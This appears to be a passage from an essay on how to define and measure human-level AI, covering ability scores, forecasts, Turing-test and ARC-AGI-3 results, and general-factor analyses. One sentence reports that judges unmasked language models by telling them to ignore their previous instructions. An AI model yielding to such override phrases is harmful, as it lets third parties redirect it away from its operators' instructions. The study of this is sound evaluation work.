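| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
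| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

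Each ability has smaller parts. In reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind some examples) counts for 4%, deduction and working out what other people believe count for 2% each, and planning and adapting to feedback count for 1% each. GPT-5 got full marks for all of these except induction, where it got half, and adapting to feedback, where it got none. The memory tests include recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day and summarising a novel draft from the day before. Almost any adult can do these things, but neither model scored any points on them.

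These tasks help with a problem that Ernest Davis describes in a chapter for the OECD on giving human tests to AI. People designed those tests to compare people, or to judge whether a person is fit for something, so the results can mislead when the test taker is a machine. An accountancy exam doesn't test whether candidates will remember their client tomorrow, because everyone who takes it will. A machine could pass the exam and still lack this ability.

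Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their tasks exclude physical skills, sample only part of general knowledge, and use examples in English that aren't culturally neutral. The framework lists tasks but has no fixed set of questions. People grade each system by hand using the best tests available, so different graders may reach different total scores. A score of 100% would correspond to someone who had mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring abilities frequently found in well-educated individuals, not the combined skills of all such people. A machine therefore doesn't have to know every profession, but a person who had all ten abilities in full would still be close to a composite of different people.

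They also say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. If memory storage were left out, it would score 63%. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

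The profile is also the more useful result for the regular-person criterion, because the criterion demands every ability. Excellent mathematics can't make up for a missing memory, and a total of 90% doesn't mean that a machine is nine-tenths of the way there. The table is also a limited guide to current systems, because developers have released stronger models since GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues complain more broadly that earlier attempts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Their own proposal, which has no scores so far, would collect those comparisons using private test questions that are new to the systems and independent checks of the results.

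### The wording changes the forecast

Forecasts of when machines will match people depend heavily on which definition the forecaster uses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones. The first was "high-level machine intelligence", a term from the group's earlier work. The EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence* quotes a 2017 survey that defines it as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was the point when machines could take over every occupation.

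The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead, it was 69 years later. The researchers may have pictured a whole workplace with all its complications when they read "occupation", and something small and well defined when they read "task". A newspaper could have reported either date as the year when AI researchers expect machines to replace people.

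A single forecaster's date for AGI also depends on the definition. In late 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected full AGI three to six years after that.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions on when AGI will arrive. Its July 2026 list of questions gives August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, whose tests include a school mathematics exam and an old video game, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car from instructions. A third question, about parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, has a harder test still. A reader with a physics degree from a leading university, commenting under *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, wasn't at all confident of passing it.

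*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expects it in 2047. These dates are about two decades later than Metaculus's date for a weakly general system, but the forecasts come from different people, so the wording of the definitions can't account for the whole gap. The two dates from Legg and the two from AI Impacts are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts.

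### Are people a usable yardstick?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that comparing machines with people is a mistake because people aren't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people have trouble noticing what they can't do. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Programs on ordinary computers now play far better than he does, so he is good only by human standards. On this view, definitions of AGI that take people as the model of generality are self-contradictory.

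Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they have.

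This disagreement makes little difference to the regular-person criterion, because it is about the word "general", which JoshuaZ's phrase doesn't contain. If a machine can do everything Carol does at work and at home, people will want to know about it whether or not she counts as a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues have another objection that is harder to answer. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues unnecessarily narrow, because machines may also do important things that no person can. They would rather aim for systems that can learn to beat people at anything important that people do, and also do what people can't. But someone would then have to decide what is important, which raises the problem of choosing tasks again.

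Majumdar's criticism is more basic. People differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or budget on which to compare them, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point. Majumdar would score a machine by a formula like this one:

generality of A = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here A is the machine, μ is the mix of tasks, Π is the rule for scoring each task and B is the budget. Majumdar argues that unless someone specifies these, a claim that a machine is AGI is undefined, so it can't be true or false.

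An examiner can give "human-level" a fixed meaning for a particular test by specifying which people the machine must match, on which tasks, and under what conditions. The population could be adults in one country who finished secondary school. A few thousand of them could keep diaries for a week, and the examiner could draw tasks at random from the diaries. Machines and people would then do the same tasks with the same tools, time and spending limit, and the people's success rate would be the pass mark. Someone could still object that the diaries miss what matters most about people.

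Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a machine lose its AGI status. Any pass mark has this weakness, because a machine that only just passes will fail if the test gets slightly harder. Average scores are steadier, since replacing 2% of the tasks can't move the average by more than 0.02 if scores run from 0 to 1. Examiners can therefore avoid much of the problem by publishing the score as well as the verdict. Rewording every task could move the average much further, because a machine that has memorised the old versions might fail many of the new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to detect such memorisation.

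Majumdar also shows that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake. Examiners who accept a small risk of error can still learn a lot from a sample. If a machine completes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the whole pool, because a machine that failed 1% or more would complete all 300 at most about 5% of the time. That supports the claim that the machine can do nearly everything in the diaries, but no sample can show that it can do everything in them. Some important tasks may also be missing, since few people will write in any given week that a colleague collapsed and they had to decide what to do.

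## Have machines met such criteria?

The tests researchers have run cover much less of ordinary life than a week of diaries would. Two are fairly close in spirit to the regular-person criterion. In the Turing test, a machine competes directly with an ordinary person, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks use tasks that members of the public can do without special training. Machines have recently done very well on both, and some people now say that AGI has arrived.

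### Turing's game with real judges

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two experiments based on Turing's imitation game, one with 126 undergraduates and one with 158 people recruited online. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would pick the program about half the time, so a program passed if judges picked it at a rate not significantly below 50%.

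The programs were three large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), gives the share of games in which judges took the program for the person:

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
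|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 received some background information and a request to convince the judge that it was human, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models after trying five sets of instructions with seven models. The top rows therefore show what a model could do with a lot of human help.

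In Jones and Bergen's test, judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27% of the time, well below the 70% Turing forecast. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from Turing's criterion, which compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. Jones and Bergen compared its results with chance instead.

A perfect imitation would score 50%. A program can do better only if judges look for signs of humanity that it shows more reliably than people do. In these games, judges made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, and they most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdicts. Judges were right most often when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says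 the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

A capability criterion doesn't measure whether a machine can pass as a person. Judges were unusually accurate when they based their verdict on a witness not knowing something, so a program had to hide some of its abilities to avoid being identified as a machine. The regular-person criterion requires a machine to do *at least* what a person can do, and never penalises it for knowing more.

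Five minutes is also very short, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the extra time, judges still took GPT-5 for the person in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

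Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only a rule to keep its answers about as long as the person's.

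In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, it's still possible that Finnish judges can spot the model about two times in three, so the result is weaker evidence than the American studies. It does suggest that newer models need less help to appear human. Benjamin Bergen had said that earlier models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

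The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Segersven and Henttonen argue that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and that the result depends on the judges as well as the machine. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model was fluent in climbing slang but unconvincing about fear and training. The American undergraduates may likewise have done better than the online participants because they could ask one another about life on campus.

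In typed conversations of up to fifteen minutes, machines can do what an ordinary person does when asked to show a stranger that they are human. None of these experiments tested whether machines could do the same with colleagues who talk to them every day for a year, and who will notice things that a stranger misses.

### Puzzles made for ordinary people

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone picks up new skills, so he wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for and that need only very basic knowledge. He created ARC-AGI, named after its original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

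People find these puzzles easy. Aguilera Briones notes that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set. The competition's own report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly tries a solution to a single puzzle, gets feedback and improves it. Four leading AI companies also published ARC-AGI scores for their models that year, which gave them a commercial reason to do well on the benchmark.

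The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is before planning how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured human performance by testing about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Each received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience.

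ARC Prize says that humans can solve every one of the games, but this doesn't mean that each participant could solve them all. Someone who was quick at the maze may have got stuck on another game, and people who never finished a level don't affect the baseline. The baseline is therefore closer to a composite of different people than to any one member of the public, and a machine that matches it has probably done better than most people would across the whole set.

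Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize reported that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

### Why Astra has two scores

The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on the model's moves and determines what the model still has available for its next move.

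In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra wrote terse notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to lengthen one part of a mechanism and shorten another. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

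| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the hidden reasoning mattered more than reasoning for longer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

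The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW did so too, and later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

For the regular-person criterion, 99.9% seems the more relevant figure. The people who played the games could remember what they had just been thinking, and a machine that keeps its reasoning is more like them than one that has to leave itself notes. This also fits Burnell and colleagues' advice to test a whole system with its built-in tools. ARC Prize sets a stricter standard and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too.

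In a third set-up, Astra could also run code. It wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats this as a different kind of test because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

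OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saaturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark can show almost no further improvement. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a perfect score is good evidence that Astra can quickly learn games of that kind. It is much weaker evidence that Astra could learn to run a school canteen, where success has no exact definition and the children's tastes keep changing.

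### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers think that machines had done enough even before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, call the evidence "clear". The authors are Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of UC San Diego. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

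According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single decisive test, as people do when they judge one another. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that a standard excluding them for missing the third would also exclude nearly everyone.

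They also list things that general intelligence doesn't require. Every person makes mistakes and is unable to do some mental tasks, so a machine needn't be free of error or able to do every task either. It also needn't work like a brain or have a body. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose physical limits didn't diminish his intelligence.

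This is a reasonable defence of the claim that language models are generally intelligent, but it doesn't show that they meet the regular-person criterion. Hawking's case shows that someone can be brilliant without being able to carry a suitcase, but a machine that can't carry one still can't do everything a regular person can. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about the word "intelligence", an employer would still have to find out which jobs the machine can do.

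*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The terms differ because many definitions of AGI require particular performances that the ordinary idea of general intelligence doesn't. The reply's larger objection is to the question itself.

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree with Chen and colleagues about both what "AGI" means and what current machines can do. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that counting benchmark scores as AGI has weakened the term. In their view, current systems have trouble with long tasks, lack lasting goals and depend on people to set up and check their work.

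Their evidence varies in strength. They cite studies of occupations to argue that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those studies date from 2023, well before GPT-4.5, let alone Astra. They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity only slightly over ten years. Productivity depends on much besides what machines can do, so the forecast is weak evidence about whether a machine could do a receptionist's job.

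A study of medical AI gives stronger reason to doubt test scores. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that models kept answering accurately when researchers removed key information from the questions, but became unreliable after small changes to the test. A doctor who can give the right diagnosis without seeing the scan hasn't shown that they can read scans. The models had probably learned something about the questions that helped only on the test.

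Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. However, the difference was visible in the behaviour. Regular people can recognise when to say "I'm not sure", so an examiner could add that ability to the list.

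### Moving goalposts and weak samples

People who think that critics will never be satisfied can point to a long history. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which chess mattered much less. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" in this way to protect humanity's special status. The article also cites a friend of its writer, who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

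*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, tests the complaint on a 2021 magazine article that listed four things AI couldn't do: learn continuously, understand cause and effect, reason about ethics, and use common sense. As an example of lacking common sense, a machine struggled to say what a man ate when told that he ordered a steak in a restaurant and left a big tip.

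Three years later, the post found that GPT-4 answered most common-sense questions of this kind correctly. It still couldn't retain anything for long without further training. It was also poor at working out causes, though the post's author thought that many people were too. He doubted that even a machine that could do all four things on the list would convince the person who wrote it.

That would be unfair if the writer had promised to accept those four things as enough. But people can have good reasons for dropping a test after a machine passes it. Someone in 1974 who thought that playing chess took intelligence was probably generalising from people, since those who play chess well can usually follow a conversation and plan a holiday too. Deep Blue could do neither, so its victory showed that chess was a poor guide to a machine's other abilities, and it made sense to stop using chess as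 a test of intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks in general. A benchmark isolates a few skills under controlled conditions, so it covers only a small sample of what people do. A good score is even less informative when developers have trained the system on the benchmark or on material that closely resembles it. They also cite the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which some people reported had passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Jones and Bergen's experiments are much better controlled, but most of their judges still chatted about daily life instead of trying to find out what the program could do.

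The regular-person criterion offers a way to tell whether a new test changes the standard or better samples the abilities it already requires. Because the criterion requires every ability regular people have, critics can keep proposing tests of things regular people could already do without changing the standard. When a machine has mastered small games, critics can fairly ask whether it can learn a colleague's filing system. Asking it to write prizewinning fiction or make a fortune on the stock market, which Scientific American mentions among today's expectations, changes the standard, because almost no regular person can do either.

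By this rule, ARC Prize hasn't moved the goalposts. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it designs each version to measure what still separates machines from people. But its plans for the next generation include tests of open-ended innovation and self-improvement, and a machine could fail a test of self-improvement and still meet the regular-person criterion.

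Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is one contract that depends on the word "AGI". It gives Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify that declaration. If the experts choose their tests only after seeing what the system can do, the company they rule against will have a reasonable complaint.

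### What machines can and can't yet do

Nobody has shown that any machine meets the regular-person criterion as JoshuaZ worded it. The evidence for its parts is very uneven:

| Ability | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Typed conversation with a stranger | Met for up to 15 minutes in English, with a persona; one small study suggests the same for longer games in Finnish |
| Learning a small unfamiliar game | Met when the model keeps its reasoning between moves; 62.7% when it has only its notes |
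| Academic problem solving | Met, and well beyond what most people can do, according to Chen and colleagues |
| Admitting uncertainty when evidence is thin | Unmet in the news experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe |
| Remembering new things days later | Unmet by GPT-5 in the 2025 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Doing a whole job without supervision | Disputed |
| Everyday physical tasks | Untested in any of these studies |

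The memory result may be out of date, but Astra's two scores suggest that memory still matters. Its adapter let it keep track of a single game. A person who learned the maze on Monday could also still play it on Friday, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that kind of memory.

Physical tasks are the clearest reason to say that machines haven't met the full criterion. Chen and colleagues claim that intelligence doesn't require the ability to change a nappy or unblock a sink, but they don't claim that language models can do either. If the criterion covers only mental tasks, it's much harder to say whether machines have met it. Machines probably already do better than a regular person on most mental tasks that have a clear question and take less than an hour.

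The biggest gap in the evidence is in tasks that people do over weeks or months. An ordinary person can train a new colleague and notice in the third week that he is only pretending to follow, or look after an elderly parent and realise that she has stopped cooking for herself. The Turing tests ended within two hours and the human players of ARC-AGI-3 had 90-minute sessions, so neither could show whether a machine can do such tasks.

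## What does the word say that a list of abilities does not?

Calling a machine intelligent suggests something about how it will do on tasks beyond those it has already passed, which a list of the passed tasks does not. When people call a new colleague intelligent because she untangled the staff rota, they also expect her to learn the accounts quickly and to spot the catch in a supplier's offer. The best case for keeping the word is that it implies abilities occur together, so that success at some tasks predicts success at others.

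### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which psychologists call *g*, caused this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ from person to person.

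To get a figure like this, statisticians look for the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. They call it the first component. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

The top line is one test's correlation with itself, which is 1, plus its correlations with the other k − 1 tests. With ten unrelated tests, r is 0 and the share is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, the same as any single test accounts for. If r is 0.5, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 55%.

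Moderate correlations are therefore enough to produce a general factor as large as the one found in people. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has objected that the factor may be a statistical artefact. The formula shows why someone might think so, since a large first component follows automatically from the correlations, and finding one adds no evidence about what causes them.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. A mind might have 100 small, unrelated abilities that all matter equally, with each test drawing on a random 50 of them. Any two tests would then share about 25 abilities, which would give them a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for about 55% of the variance, even though this mind has no general ability.

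Krakauer also cites a finding that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. In Thomson's kind of mind, total scores on two separate sets of twenty tests would also correlate at about 0.95, because each set would draw on nearly all the small abilities in similar proportions. The finding therefore does not establish that the tests all measure one thing. Another possibility is that abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history.

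The correlations are real on all of these accounts, and an employer can use them without knowing their cause. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.5, someone who is above average on one has a two in three chance of being above average on the other. Pothos and Widdows (2025) note in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that such tests also predict job performance, academic success and how long people live.

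The reason abilities go together across a population matters more when someone wants to change one of them, or to apply the pattern to a new kind of mind. As people get older, they tend to get worse at solving unfamiliar problems and better at tasks that depend on vocabulary and other knowledge. So abilities that go together across a population can move in opposite directions within one person.

### The same pattern in AI systems

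Researchers can run the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered 29 models and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text).

Later studies mostly found a single dominant factor. Krakauer reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They called it "achievement" instead of intelligence because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill with unfamiliar problems. The same year, Ruan and colleagues condensed models' benchmark scores into a few components and used them to predict performance on other tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied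 Ruan and colleagues' method to nineteen sets of reasoning problems, leaving out one set at a time. The first component accounted for at least 73% of the variance each time.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.72 between benchmarks. On this evidence, general ability summarises the performance of AI models better than that of people.

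Krakauer found an even larger share, 90%, among 19 models scored on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. But the factor may be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, as Krakauer acknowledges.

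### How forty-one benchmarks become one number

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to track progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. A simple average wouldn't work, because no model has taken every test, and the old tests are too easy for new models. Epoch AI therefore borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

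1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different values of α. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, where α is 0.08.

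Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, linking the benchmarks through models tested on several of the same ones. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix Celsius. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that capabilities estimated this way rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the calculation used no dates.

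How much ability a point on the index represents depends on the assumptions in the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. Likewise, a score of 160 would not mean that a model had improved on GPT-5 by exactly half as much as GPT-5 improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

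The index can't by itself show that models have a general ability, since the method would assign each model one number whatever the data looked like. The evidence depends on how well that number predicts the individual scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match. In a separate analysis of the raw scores, it found that the first component accounted for about half of the variance. This is less than in the other recent studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied.

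A single number also hides what a model is good at. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, argues more broadly that any single index hides the differences between a model's abilities. A hospital choosing a model to read X-rays should look at how well it reads X-rays rather than at its overall score.

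### Why models' scores rise together

Large libraries usually have more cookbooks and more atlases than small ones, so across a hundred libraries the two numbers would be strongly correlated. But buying a cookbook doesn't get a library an atlas. The correlation exists because libraries with bigger budgets buy more of everything.

AI models may be similar. Developers have made successive models larger and trained them on more text, including more law and more chemistry. The newer models would do better at both subjects even if learning law did not help with chemistry. Many developers also train on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and all of them know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

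Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 across the nineteen sets of problems, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could predict. At that level, the formula still gives a first component with about half of the variance. Krakauer made a similar correction for release date, and the first component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. Neither correction removes the effect of shared training data, so the remaining correlation may not come from a general ability.

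Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models in the sample. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. It warns that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. It is easy to predict that a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at a new task, but these correlations are much less help to an employer choosing between two models released in the same month.

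*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

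The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, which apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

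The difference between the two worlds matters for the regular-person criterion. In a deep world, a machine that passed a varied sample of tasks would probably manage most of the rest. In a contingent world, it would probably manage the tasks its developers had worked on, so an examiner would have to find out which tasks they had left out.

### Uneven abilities

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that a machine has the abilities that usually go together in people. The factor describes how models differ, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test doesn't affect the general factor. So someone who knew that a model came top on every benchmark could still be wrong to expect it to remember yesterday's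 meeting.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong general factor and an unusual pattern of abilities in the same study. They gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and does well by not reopening boxes that can't contain one. People averaged 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures. With a record of their earlier moves, they averaged 0.98 across all versions, so their main difficulty was evidently remembering where they had looked. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information.

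Only eleven people took this test, and developers have since released stronger models, so the exact scores matter less than the mismatch. Across the tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse in roughly the same conditions as people did. The other eight models did not follow this pattern, and some did relatively better where people struggled. An examiner who gave a model like those eight only the tasks people find hardest, assuming it could do the easier ones, would have tested the wrong things.

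### Intelligence as learning

Chollet designed ARC-AGI around the idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, which doesn't depend on correlations between tests. In 2019 he argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. A fair comparison of efficiency has to account for what each learner already knew and how much it practiced.

Suppose one machine can do all twenty tasks in an office after training on millions of examples of each. Another can do only fifteen, but it can learn a new task from an afternoon's instruction. If the office changes its software and ten of the tasks change with it, the second machine could be ahead within two weeks. The manager could not have predicted this from a list of the tasks each machine could do before the change.

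Like Muehlhauser's ratio, Chollet's definition divides an achievement by the resources it required, which for Chollet are mostly experience. The definition also explains why Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their general factor intelligence. A model can score highly on twelve benchmarks because it has already learned a great deal, and the score doesn't show how much training that took.

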